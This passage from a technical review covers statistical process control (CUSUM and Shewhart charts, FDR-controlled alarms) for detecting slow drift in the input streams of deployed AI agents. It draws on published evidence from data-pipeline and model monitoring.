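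They let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate below q at any moment within B hours, an alarm on the r highest-scoring of K streams requires each of those r to score at least KB/(qr). For 200 streams, one week and q = 10%, a single stream needs a score of 336,000, and ten streams that drift together need 33,600 each. On a CUSUM with k = 0.5, those scores correspond to h = 12.7 and h = 10.4, so a fault that affects ten streams needs four or five fewer hours of evidence in each. The guarantee holds even when streams are dependent, as measures from one source usually are. For teams that often add or remove tools, *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) extends this kind of control to a changing set of streams.

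### Setting limits from costs

None of these methods determines how many false alarms are worth accepting. SAS lists economic design as one of three main ways to choose a CUSUM's settings, alongside run lengths and error probabilities. It requires three rough figures: the cost of an investigation (A), the cost of an hour of undetected degradation (D), and the average time between real shifts in a stream (T hours). The average hourly cost of monitoring one stream is then

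A/ARL0 + D × ARL1/T.

For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and one-sigma shifts, the approximations above put the minimum at ARL0 = T × A/(2D). If an investigation costs $100 and each stream has a real shift about once a year, the best settings are:

| Cost of an undetected hour | ARL0 (hours) | h | False alarms across 200 streams | Delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 219,000 | 11.1 | One every 46 days | 23 |
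| $20 | 21,900 | 8.8 | One every 4.6 days | 18 |
| $200 | 2,190 | 6.5 | 2.2 a day | 13 |

A tenfold error in the estimated cost of degradation changes the delay by less than five hours, so rough guesses are good enough to start with. However, the same error changes the number of false alarms tenfold, and the formula assumes that the tenth investigation of the day costs no more than the first. In practice the tenth probably gets less attention, so a team should also cap the total number of alarms at what its staff can investigate.

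Streams don't all need the same alarm limit h. A price feed that an agent uses to place orders might have a limit of 6.5, and a feed that only supplies background reading might have 11. If an agent writes bad figures into a database that it later reads, the harm may compound, so that each hour of delay does more damage than the last. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the CUSUM for compounding harm, which adds a small constant to the sum at every step and so signals sooner on weak evidence.

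### Testing the charts before anyone gets an alert

Before a chart can page anyone, the team should check that it behaves as the calculations predict. The first test repeats the baseline procedure's run on healthy past data, but counts the alarms from all the streams together and restarts the sum after each one. The streams are pooled because an ARL0 of 70,700 hours, about eight years, is too long to test on a single stream. Two weeks of data from 200 streams contain 67,200 points and should produce about one false alarm. If the streams were independent, four or more false alarms would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so a count that high probably means that the limits ignore correlation or a daily cycle.

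Next, the team adds drift of known size to the same data. Singh's experiment is a useful model because it starts with a drift-free run, then adds shifts of several sizes, and records both false alarms and time to detection. For the feed, the shifts might be a step of 3 minutes, a step of 1.5 minutes and a ramp of 0.7 minutes a day. Altering individual records is better than altering the hourly means because it also tests the code that computes them. No altered record should reach 60 minutes, or the hard threshold would catch the drift first.

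The test drifts should start at many different times, including nights and weekends. With h = 10, the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift averages 20 hours with a standard deviation of about 9, so a single trial gives a poor estimate of the average. Fifty trials estimate it to within about three hours. An alarm before the drift starts counts as a false alarm, not an early detection.

The last test runs on live data without paging anyone. TDWI's *From Reactive to Proactive*, a trade article by an engineer at Amazon Advertising, recommends this "shadow mode" for every new check. The check records what it would have flagged, and the team lets it send alerts only once most of its flags have proved to be real problems. A check that blocks data needs to be right almost every time, because a false positive stops the business. Someone has to investigate the recorded alarms during this period for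 the team to learn how often they are right. Four weeks is probably the minimum, since it covers each weekday four times and should produce roughly two false alarms at h = 10.

### Answering an alarm

The investigation starts with dating the change, because every later check depends on the date. With h = 10, a one-sigma shift is about 20 hours old on average when the alarm arrives, and a slow ramp may be several days old. The last time the CUSUM was at zero gives a starting estimate, and the search should begin a day or two before it. If the agent can move money or delete records, it makes sense to pause those actions before investigating.

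The next step is to check the change logs, starting with the team's own. A new model version, an edited prompt, a different token cap or a bug in the harness's clock can shift a stream while its source stays the same. The supplier's release notes and status page come next. A team that deploys every day will always find some change close to the estimated date, so a match in time isn't enough to identify the cause. The change should also explain the direction and rough size of the shift. If the change is easy to undo, undoing it is the best test.

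Comparing related streams narrows the search further:

| What moved | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Only this stream | One field or endpoint, or a false alarm |
| Several measures from the same source | The source, or the wrapper that calls it |
| The same measure in many sources | The harness, its clock or the network |
| The agent's tool parameters, but not the results of fixed queries | The model or the prompt |

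On an unchanged stream with k = 0.5, the upper sum is above 5 less than 1% of the time. Unless the related streams normally move together, finding two or three of them above 5 on the same day is good evidence of a shared cause, even if they haven't signalled.

Known-answer queries then show whether the contents are wrong or only late. If the feed's records are older but still correct, this only harms answers to questions where a few minutes matter. Wrong answers are more serious, even if the shift on the chart is small. If 50 randomly chosen queries all return the right answer, up to about 6% of the source's records could still be wrong.

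The team can now decide what to do with the agent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists recalibration, fallback, auditing, human review and suspending a feature as possible responses to an alarm about a deployed model. For a drifting input, the choice is mainly between three:

- **Warn** when the data are still usable. Users should see how old or incomplete the data are, and the agent should have permission to say that it can't answer. A warning in the prompt did little on its own in Dip and colleagues' tests.
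- **Switch source** when the contents are wrong or too old and a second source is available. That source needs its own baseline and its own known-answer queries, and it shouldn't get its data from the same supplier.
- **Stop the agent**, or at least the tasks that use this input, when the contents are wrong, there is no substitute, and the agent takes actions that people can't easily reverse.

After a repair, the team can restart the sum at half its limit. It should also record how each alarm ended. TDWI recommends giving every check an owner and retiring checks that are too often wrong. However, an alarm with no known cause isn't necessarily false, so it needs a separate label. If each of the 200 streams shifts about once a year, charts with h = 10 should give about 200 real alarms and 25 false ones a year. If most investigations find nothing, real shifts are much rarer than assumed, the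 limits are wrong, or the investigations are missing the causes.

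## Evidence from the monitoring of data pipelines

Companies have monitored recurring data feeds for years, and their experience helps show whether the methods in the previous sections work in practice. A data pipeline is a series of scheduled jobs that copy data from a source, transform it and load it into tables. Like an agent's tool calls, these jobs can finish without errors while the data they deliver gets worse. Systems from Microsoft and Meta that set their limits from past data did better than most of the alternatives their developers tried. But nearly all the published tests used sudden faults, and the best-documented systems would often miss a slow, steady decline in data quality.

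Slow detection is common even at companies with large data teams. Uber's *D3* (2023), a post about the company's drift-detection system, reports that users found many data problems by hand, weeks or months after the problems began. Uber divided its 2022 incidents into those in which all the data were missing and those in which only part was missing. Complete losses were easier to detect because they usually came from a failed job or an outage.

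### The inMarket incident

Arun (2026), in *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, describes a partial loss at inMarket, an advertising company where Arun was a senior data engineer. inMarket received events such as clicks from an advertising network, which renamed a field without notice. The pipeline used that field to match records from different datasets, so records stopped matching and the counts of people in each audience segment were 40% wrong. For 11 days every job finished without an error and no alert fired. The company found out when a client noticed that its campaign was doing badly.

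Arun argues that when a pipeline processes billions of events a day, a 40% drop can go unnoticed within normal variation for days. People glancing at a dashboard may miss such a drop, but a Shewhart chart of the daily segment count would probably have caught it. If the count's normal day-to-day standard deviation is 10% of its mean, a 40% drop is a four-sigma shift, and a three-sigma chart has an 84% chance of signalling on the first day. If the standard deviation is 20%, the drop is only two sigma. The Shewhart chart then takes about six days on average to signal and has a 15% chance of missing the whole 11-day fault, while a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about four days. If the count varies even more, the lower three-sigma limit can fall below zero, and the Shewhart chart then can't signal a drop at all.

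It would be better to chart the share of incoming events that have a match, because changes in traffic hardly affect it. Arun's remedy is to compare each incoming schema with a registry before processing starts, which would catch a renamed field within seconds. This hard threshold suits this fault well. It might not help if the network kept the field's name but changed the format of the identifiers in it, but the share of matches would still fall.

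In a second incident at inMarket, a supplier's feed stopped and left an empty folder for each day's data. The check in place tested only whether the folder existed, so the job wrote an empty result and reported success. A client was again the first to notice, by which time three days of data were missing. A rule requiring at least one row in the folder would have caught this problem without a chart.

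Arun also cites a 2023 survey by Monte Carlo, a company that sells data monitoring, in which 68% of data teams said they took four hours or more on average to detect an incident. The figure leaves out incidents that nobody detected, so it probably understates how long detection takes.

### Fixed limits in Google's and Amazon's tools

Before these newer systems, the best-known tools for checking data pipelines were Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) and Amazon's Deequ. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of Google's product teams used the system behind TFDV to check several petabytes of data a day. With both tools, engineers write the rules in code. *Auto-Validate by-History* gives a Deequ example in which every rule is a hard threshold: a table's review IDs must be unique, its marketplace column must never be empty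 and must name one of five countries, and its years can't be negative.

TFDV can also compare distributions. In one example, the share of rows that belong to any one company may change by at most 0.1 percentage points from one batch to the next. Like the fixed cut-offs for PSI, this limit ignores sample size. With 10,000 rows per batch, a company with a 10% share will breach it by chance about four times in five. With 10 million rows, chance breaches will almost never happen, but the limit still can't detect a slow change because it compares each batch only with the previous one. The company's share could fall by 0.05 points a day, from 10% to 7% in two months, without breaching the limit.

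Microsoft's researchers tested both tools with the recommended settings and found high precision (most alerts were right) but low recall (the tools missed many faults). The researchers blame the low recall on fixed settings that don't adapt to each pipeline. Careful tuning by hand would presumably have improved the results.

### Limits learned from past runs at Microsoft

The system in *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) sets the limits automatically. It computes measures such as the row count, the mean and the share of values present for each of a column's past runs, typically 30. The limits for a measure are μ ± β, where μ is its average over those runs and β is the distance from that average to each limit. Each pair of limits therefore works as a Shewhart chart that checks one run at a time.

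The system chooses β from an upper bound on the false-positive rate. Its most general bound is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

false-positive rate ≤ (σ/β)².

Suppose a column is normally 90% complete, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% are five sigma from the mean, so the bound is 1/25, or 4%. That is far too high for a company with thousands of pipelines. Guaranteeing 0.1% requires a β of √1,000 = 31.6 sigma, which would let completeness fall from 90% to 59% without an alert. If the measure follows a normal distribution, 3.3 sigma is enough, and the lower limit is 86.7%.

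| Bound | Used for | Limit for a 0.1% rate | Upper limit on the example feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | Any measure | 31.6 sigma | 107 minutes |
| Cantelli (one-sided) | Distances between distributions | 31.6 sigma | 107 minutes |
| Normal | Counts, means and completeness | 3.3 sigma | 22 minutes |

A limit that assumes nothing about the distribution is very loose. On the feed, it would be 107 minutes for the hourly mean, which is useless because the harness already rejects any record that is 60 minutes old. Cantelli's inequality covers only one side of the distribution, which suits distances because only large ones are worrying, but at such low rates it gives almost the same limit.

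The system uses the normal bound for counts and averages because sums over many independent rows are close to normal. This reasoning covers variation between individual rows but not changes that affect a whole run at once, such as a holiday, so the 0.1% is only approximate for counts and averages.

Even Chebyshev's guarantee holds only if the team knows the true mean and standard deviation. If a job outputs exactly the same number of rows every time, except for one healthy run in 100 that is ten times larger, there is a 74% chance that 30 past runs include no large one. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the next large run causes a false alarm. The false-positive rate is therefore at least 0.7%, seven times the target. On Microsoft's pipelines, however, the actual rate stayed below the target, probably because the inequalities are so conservative.

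A column can have several rules, as long as their false-positive rates add up to no more than a fixed limit. To choose the rules, the system damages copies of the column in 60 ways, based on ten common types of fault, such as missing values or a change of unit. It then picks the rules that catch the most additional damage relative to their false-positive rates. For example, a table that always has one row for each of the 50 US states gets a rule that requires exactly 50 distinct states. Numeric columns typically got three rules. The results were about as good when the researchers left out distances between distributions, so a team could store summaries of past runs instead of the data.

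Some measures have no stable mean, such as the daily row count of a growing website, which might rise from 100,000 to 152,000 over the history. The system therefore runs the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, a standard test of stationarity, on each measure's history. If the history doesn't pass, the system replaces each value with its change since the previous run or an earlier one, such as the run on the same day last week. This is called differencing. The system drops the measure if no version passes. This step clearly improved the results on numeric columns and made less difference on text columns. However, differencing also makes slow drift almost undetectable, as the section on baselines showed.

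### Testing on 2,000 production columns

The researchers followed 1,000 numeric and 1,000 text columns through 60 consecutive daily or hourly runs. To count false alarms, they used each method to check a run for faults based on the 30 runs before it. This gave 60,000 tests, and they counted every alarm as false. They inspected 100 of the columns by hand to check that the data were healthy and found no faults.

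The paper measured recall by replacing the next batch with one of 20 similar-looking columns from elsewhere in the company's data, which gave 40,000 tests. A second benchmark used ten common types of fault. The paper reports precision and recall only in graphs, but its system outperformed more than 20 alternatives on both benchmarks. These included TFDV, Deequ, two of Microsoft's Azure products and several machine-learning methods. Precision was best with 28 days of history, but seven days was enough for competitive results.

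Precision in such a test is higher than a team would see in practice, because 40% of the test cases contained faults. A method with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80% would give 32,000 correct alarms and 60 false ones on this benchmark, a precision of 99.8%. In a company where one batch in 1,000 is faulty, the same method would have a precision of about 44%. That could still be good enough if each alarm is quick to check.

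The bigger limitation for sub-threshold drift is that every fault appears in full in a single batch. Some faults are small, such as replacing 1% of the values with blanks, but none grows from one run to the next. The system also caught all three real incidents that Microsoft's engineers supplied. In the one the paper illustrates, a daily file grew from about 4 KB to 21 KB and returned to normal the next day.

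### Grouping related features at Meta

*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes GATE, a system for pipelines at Meta that keep retraining recommendation models on the latest data. These models use tens of thousands of features, or input columns. An undetected fault can spoil the next version of the model, while a false alarm blocks retraining and leaves an outdated model in use.

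Meta's engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to tune its alert thresholds by hand. Schema checks remained in place, but corrupted data got past them.

GATE summarises each day's data with six statistics per feature:

- the share of values present
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of distinct values
- the frequency of the most common value
- the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's

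The method converts each statistic to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is from its average over the previous seven days. It then groups features that tend to move together, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and averages the absolute z-scores within each group. It sends an alert if the day's group averages are far from those of even the most similar earlier days.

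The grouping matters because seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. For normally distributed data, about 3% of healthy readings fall more than three estimated standard deviations from a seven-day average, compared with 0.27% when the team knows the true mean and standard deviation. With 20,000 features, each statistic would produce about 600 false signals a day instead of 54. Averaging over a group reduces the effect of one noisy feature and turns a fault that affects 50 related features into one signal.

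Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on real failures in a month of data from each of two pipelines. They counted a day as a failure if the model's error or miscalibration rose past a set level or clicks fell sharply. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of failures, GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier nearest-neighbour method on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times. On a measure that averages precision over all possible thresholds, GATE scored 2.3 times as high as the earlier method on the first pipeline but only 0.9 times as high on the second.

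This is better evidence than a test with injected faults because the failures were real, but there were few of them. The first pipeline had between five and ten failure days, depending on how severe a drop had to be to count. On the second, between 44% and 59% of days were failures, so an alert every day would have been right about half the time. The researchers also chose the 90% threshold when they already knew the failures, which a team just starting to monitor can't do.

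GATE also helped find causes. In one case, a model's performance had dropped, and several days of searching had not revealed the cause because most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound. An agent team could do the same with related streams from one source.

However, Shankar and colleagues designed GATE to tolerate "slower, expected drift", such as gradual change in a feature that measures someone's age. That makes sense for a model that regularly retrains on new data, but for an agent that reads a feed, a slow rise in the age of the records is the fault that the agent's team wants to catch.

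### ING's popmon and its choice of reference

Brugman and colleagues based popmon, ING's monitoring package, directly on statistical process control. By default, it shows a yellow light when a measure is more than four standard deviations from its reference mean and a red light when it is more than seven away. They note that real data usually have longer tails than a normal distribution, and that checking many measures requires wider limits.

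Limits this wide are slow to detect small shifts. A one-sigma shift takes 740 readings on average to trigger a yellow light, which is a month of hourly data or 14 years of weekly data. The paper mentions CUSUM as a related technique, but each default light depends on a single reading.

The default reference is a bigger problem because it is the whole dataset under review, including any period after a shift. As a lasting shift fills more of the dataset, it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. If the shift covers a fraction p of the readings, those readings are on average at most

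√((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the overall mean, however large the shift is. This falls below four when p passes 1/17. In a year of daily data, a lasting shift of any size could therefore stop triggering yellow lights once it has lasted about three weeks.

Popmon users can instead choose a fixed reference from an earlier period, which may help them detect slow drift. Brugman and colleagues tested the package on eight kinds of synthetic data and could see the shifts in all of them. In the dataset with slow, incremental drift, they didn't expect the default reference or a rolling one to work. They trained a simple model on the first 10% of the data, used that part as a fixed reference, and found that the model's predictions gradually stopped matching the correct labels.

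This is a rare published test of gradual drift, but its only result is a graph, with no false-alarm rate or detection time. The input distribution stayed the same, so detecting the drift required correct labels. For an agent's inputs, the nearest equivalent to those labels is a set of queries with known answers.

### Steady ramps and learned limits

Several of these methods estimate both the mean and sigma from a window of recent runs. A rolling mean already hides much of a slow ramp. Estimating sigma from the same window hides more, because the ramp inflates the estimate.

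Suppose a stream rises by s per run, and s is large compared with the normal scatter. When the whole window of w runs is on the ramp, the new reading is s(w + 1)/2 above the window's mean, and the window's standard deviation is s√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing one by the other cancels s and leaves a z-score of

√(3(w + 1)/w).

| Method | Window | z-score on a steady ramp | Typical alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
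| Meta's seven-day z-scores | 7 runs | 1.85 | 3 |
| popmon with its rolling reference | 10 runs | 1.82 | 4 |
| Microsoft's learned limits | 30 runs | 1.76 | 3.3 |

A steeper ramp is no easier to detect, because a reading's distance from the mean grows along with the standard deviation. With a gentler ramp, the average z-score is even lower, and only random scatter can push a reading past the limit.

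A steep ramp can trigger an alarm when it starts, while most of the window is still healthy, but a moderate one usually won't. If the feed's mean age rose by 0.2 sigma an hour, its average z-score against a 30-hour window would never exceed about 1.7, even though the mean age would go from 12 minutes to about 41 in two days. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline detects a ramp half as steep in about 15 hours.

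The Microsoft system could avoid this by keeping its first set of limits, but in the published test it learned new ones for every run. Its stationarity test might also detect the trend, but the system would then remove it by differencing.

### Practice in 2026

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of current practice. It reviews 37 academic sources and 57 others, many of them the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only 9 report an evaluation in live production.

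Thresholds are still among the most common ways to detect problems, along with fixed rules, distances between distributions, and language models that grade outputs. The review doesn't list control charts among its techniques, though it may have counted some three-sigma rules as thresholds. Fifteen sources describe badly set thresholds and alert fatigue as a problem, and nine describe difficulty telling real drift from seasonal variation or noise.

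The evidence is weaker still for generative AI, which includes agents. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. Some of these report adoption figures, such as use by more than 4,000 teams, which don't show whether a tool detects faults. The review excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments, so it leaves out much laboratory research on drift detection.

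*From Ad-Hoc Scripts to Orchestrated Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline for data on software developers' productivity that uses a fixed rule to check for a 90% drop in volume. The rule catches catastrophic failures but handles weekends, holidays and subtle declines poorly. If volume shrank by 1% a day, the rule would take about 230 days to trigger, even when measuring against a fixed starting level. The pipeline's engineers are prototyping learned baselines that allow for seasonal patterns, partly to catch slow drift in API response times and data volume.

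Others use language models to write more rules. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a small set of hand-written rules found 7 of 16 test anomalies, and adding rules from a language model raised that to all 16. A larger hand-written set also found all 16, so the benefit of using the language model was less work. The experiment counted anomalies in three batches of data and didn't measure how soon the rules would detect a gradual decline.

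Meta's more recent work on software deployments may be the most useful model for monitoring an agent's inputs, though it doesn't concern data feeds. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes automatic checks that look for signs of trouble when engineers release new code. Engineers can test a proposed check on 30 days of minute-by-minute history that includes ordinary days and known incidents. Once a check is live, a daily job compares its results with what happened next, estimates its precision and recall, and shows the check's owner how often it raises false alarms. Owners can then fix a noisy check without analysing the data themselves, which makes people less likely to silence it.

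Precision and recall, which most of these evaluations use, don't measure time to detection. A system that detects a ramp on its second day and one that detects it on its thirtieth can both have perfect recall. Naveed and colleagues recommend that future studies also report detection delay and the human effort each alarm requires. Companies may already have some of the data they need for this. A team that knows when each past incident began and when someone noticed it could replay the archived data through a CUSUM and compare the detection dates. For inMarket's renamed field, the CUSUM would have to raise an alarm in less than 11 days to improve on the original detection.

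## Evidence from control charts on deployed models and agents

There seems to be no published test of control charts on an agent's inputs over weeks. The closest tests chart an agent's steps within a single run, the images that reach a medical model, or a model's error rate. They give some support for using CUSUM charts to detect small, lasting shifts. They also suggest that many input shifts do no harm, so an alarm on an input chart shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the answers have got worse.

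### A CUSUM within each agent run

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is the closest test. It applies CUSUM alarms to 2,823 agent runs using three small open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives the number of runs with real tools as 770 in one place and as all 2,823 in another. Dubey injected faults such as loops or corrupted tool results into some runs and recorded the step at which each fault began.

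The monitor works as follows:

1. It turns each step into 43 numbers in three groups. Thirty-two are a fingerprint of the step's text, four measure how unlikely the model's words were by its own estimate, and seven describe the action, including how long it took and whether it returned an error.

2. A small network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Most of the network is random and never changes. Only its last layer learns, from healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds.

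3. The monitor measures each prediction error in units of the usual error on healthy runs. The largest squared error in a group is that group's surprise.

4. Each group has its own CUSUM, which adds up surprise beyond an allowance. The monitor uses the largest of the three sums, because an average would dilute a change that affected only one group.

5. The alarm limit is the level that 5% of healthy runs would pass.

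The false-alarm rate here is per run, not per point. At 5%, an agent that completes 1,000 healthy runs a day would trigger about 50 false alarms.

Detection depended heavily on the type of fault. These are the ranges across Dubey's test sets:

| Injected fault | Runs in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48 to 100% |
| Drifting from the goal | 66 to 86% on four of five test sets |
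| A cascade of tool errors | 17 to 100% |
| Malformed JSON (a common data format) | 5 to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0 to 20% |

The last two are faults in what the agent reads, and the monitor was worst at detecting them. An agent that gets the wrong document usually carries on, so its steps look normal. Dubey then added nine measures of the tool results themselves, such as how well a result matched the query and whether it was valid JSON. With these, the monitor detected content faults in 58% of 313 runs, up from 27%. This is decent evidence for measuring inputs directly instead of inferring their faults from the agent's behaviour. Even then, the monitor could not detect a plausible but wrong number without an outside reference.

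A CUSUM also needs time to add up evidence, and many runs end too soon. Dubey's monitor detected 9 percentage points more faults than a simpler monitor with no memory when three or fewer steps followed the fault, and 40 points more when nine or more steps did. In a separate collection of agent runs, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. The monitor detected only 4.8% of all failed runs in that collection, about what random alarms at a 5% rate would catch. A stream of record ages doesn't have this problem, because it continues from one run to the next.

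Slow changes were also hard to detect. When an agent drifted gradually from its goal, every monitor based on step-by-step surprise missed it, because each step was still predictable from the previous ones.

### New models and natural failures

A monitor calibrated on one model worked poorly on another. Dubey calibrated it on runs of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama 3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, its AUC was 0.885.

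A team that monitors an agent's behaviour should therefore expect to collect a new baseline after each model update. Charts of inputs probably need a new baseline less often, because they depend less on the model.

The monitor also did badly on failures that arose naturally. Dubey ran 30 tasks with the models set to give more random output, and 11 failed. Three of the failures contained made-up counts, and the monitor caught one of those three. Overall, it ranked the failed runs no better than chance. Eleven failures is a small sample, but the result suggests injected faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

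### Simple checks compared with the monitor

Fixed checks did better than the CUSUM on the same runs. One check, which recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The CUSUM caught 54% and gave false alarms on 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%). A second check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required, and the two checks together caught 96% of failures.

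Dubey wrote the checks after looking at some of these failures, so 120 later runs provide a fairer test. In those runs, the first check caught 54% of failures and both together caught 93%, again with no false positives in the 64 healthy runs. Across all 127 healthy runs, earlier and later, there were no false positives, so the true false-positive rate is probably below about 2.4%.

For tasks with a total that can be recomputed, these checks are clearly the better choice. But they test only whether the agent used its inputs correctly, not whether the inputs were right. If a feed returns last week's prices and the agent adds them correctly, the answer still passes.

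A third check does look at inputs, comparing each tool result with the forms that tool can return, much as schema validation does. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context. That is an excellent result for a hard threshold, but the check missed more than half of the corrupted runs.

### Monitoring across runs

Xie proposes treating the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, the branch of statistics that includes the CUSUM. Each interaction, with its prompt, its response and any feedback from users or tools, gets a score Z. The score might measure how well the answer agrees with the retrieved documents, or whether a person had to correct it. The system raises an alarm at the first time t when

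W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b,

where W is a detection statistic, such as a CUSUM, and b is a limit that controls false alarms. Interactions depend on each other, so Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given what came before. After an alarm, the team may also have to discard its old estimates of how reliable the answers are and make new ones.

Xie's paper discusses a framework but reports no experiment. The framework usefully covers changes in retrieved documents and tools as well as in the model, but a change in any of these can move the score for the whole interaction. Separate charts of the inputs would help identify which one changed.

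*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows in a simulation how much the choice of baseline matters. Five agents answered 50 questions and learned from each other, while the correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A Shewhart chart tracked a single number summarizing the group's answers at each step. With a fixed baseline, the chart kept raising false alarms because the agents were learning. With a baseline of the latest 200 steps, the false alarms mostly stopped, but the chart also missed a slow decline. When one agent gradually stopped giving useful answers over 800 steps, the control limits moved with the change while the other agents' accuracy fell.

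The formula for steady ramps gives a similar result, with a ramp's z-score against a 200-step window levelling off at about 1.7, well inside three-sigma limits. Run-length figures are also calculated on the assumption that the change does not adapt to the monitor.

MOSS, Target's monitor for recommendations, compares each run with two baseline windows. Nesen and colleagues added this comparison partly to catch very gradual decay caused by upstream data. Two windows can help if one reaches back to before the decay began, but if both contain only recent runs, the baselines will decay too.

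The longest test, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), checked the outputs of 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens with those from earlier checks. This method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

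The researchers reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also passed a fixed minimum. If the readings were normally distributed, a limit of about 4.6 standard deviations would give roughly one false alarm across all the hourly checks. A limit of 12 can catch a replaced model, but it would miss a drift of a few standard deviations. The researchers also had no record of when the models had really changed, so they couldn't measure how many changes they missed. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, which is one more reason to check the model when an input stream shifts.

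### Control charts on medical images

The most direct test of charts on a model's inputs is a radiology study led by the US Food and Drug Administration, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers simulated a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. They used a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, measured how similar these were to the average features of the training images, and charted the daily mean similarity.

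In the first test, the clinic expected CT slices taken from one angle. Up to 1% of the slices were from the wrong angle for the first 30 days, and 3 to 5% were after that. The CUSUM signalled two days after the change. The three-sigma chart signalled on day 34, but most later readings were back inside its limits, so someone could easily have dismissed the alarm. In the second test, images that weren't chest X-rays rose from at most 1% of the stream to between 2 and 4%. The CUSUM signalled on the first day of the change.

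These shifts were large, however. The average share of wrong CT slices rose from 0.5% to 4%, which would have been a shift of more than four sigma in a daily count. Detection within two days is therefore good but not surprising, and the study provides little evidence about one-sigma shifts or slow ramps.

A chart can be better than a limit on single images because a single-image limit can raise many false flags. The three-sigma limit for single CT slices caught about 98% of the wrong slices but also flagged about 12% of the right ones. At 100 slices a day, that is roughly 12 false flags to find four wrong slices.

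In a third test, children's chest X-rays replaced 3 to 5% of the images. The CUSUM detected this within a day but had also given false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues think part of the reason is that X-rays of older children look like those of adults. Chance may also have contributed. The common CUSUM settings they describe, k = 0.5 and h = 4, give an ARL0 of about 168 points, so about one healthy 30-day period in six would contain a false alarm.

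The children's X-rays also came from a different dataset, so Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the chart may have responded to the hospital or equipment instead of the patients' age. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends that hospitals investigate the root cause after an alarm with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

### Charting calibration

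A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 10% of the orders it gives a 10% chance of a refund should be refunded. Franck and colleagues developed a CUSUM that detects when a model stops being well calibrated. Like other CUSUMs, it sums log-likelihood ratios, which here compare the model's predicted probability with a shifted one.

To test whether the odds of an event have doubled, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when the event happens and subtracts ln(1 + p) when it doesn't, where p is the event's predicted probability. With p = 0.1, a refund adds 0.60 and an order without one subtracts 0.10. The alarm limit comes from simulated outcomes, much like bootstrap limits, and changes with the predictions to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

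In simulations with one prediction at a time, the chart ran for an average of 234 predictions before a false alarm (ARL0) and detected doubled odds after an average of 37. Franck and colleagues also tried it on an image classifier that separated vehicles from animals, which they had trained without images of birds or planes. The chart didn't signal during the first 3,500 predictions, when all the images were of familiar kinds. From prediction 3,501, half of the images showed birds or planes, and the chart signalled at prediction 3,533.

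Detection was very fast, but it depended on choosing the right chart. Franck and colleagues ran four versions, each designed to detect a different kind of calibration loss, and two missed the change. A team that doesn't know how its model will fail should run several versions and allow for the extra false alarms.

The chart also needs the true outcome of every prediction. An agent that predicts refunds will eventually get these outcomes, but an agent that answers customers' questions mostly won't.

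### Whether a shift in the inputs does harm

Unlike calibration charts, which respond to a model's mistakes, input charts respond to any change in the inputs. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that a warning system should ignore harmless shifts, because a model that still works doesn't need retraining.

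Harmless shifts appear to be common. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) created 7,273 shifts in four datasets, including ones on house prices and bicycle hire. They left part of the data out of a model's training, then gradually added it to the model's input stream. This should expose the model's weak spots, but a test that used the true errors detected a rise in the mean error in only 1,218 cases (17%) and a rise in the share of large errors in 2,971 (41%).

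If only 17% of shifts on the 200 streams in the earlier example were harmful, about 34 of the year's 200 real alarms would reflect harmful changes. The share is probably higher for well-chosen input measures. Amoukou and colleagues changed the mix of cases that a model saw, which can make its task easier or harder. Older records, missing fields and truncated results nearly always make an agent's task harder, though a small change may not affect its answers.

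### Tests that signal only when errors rise

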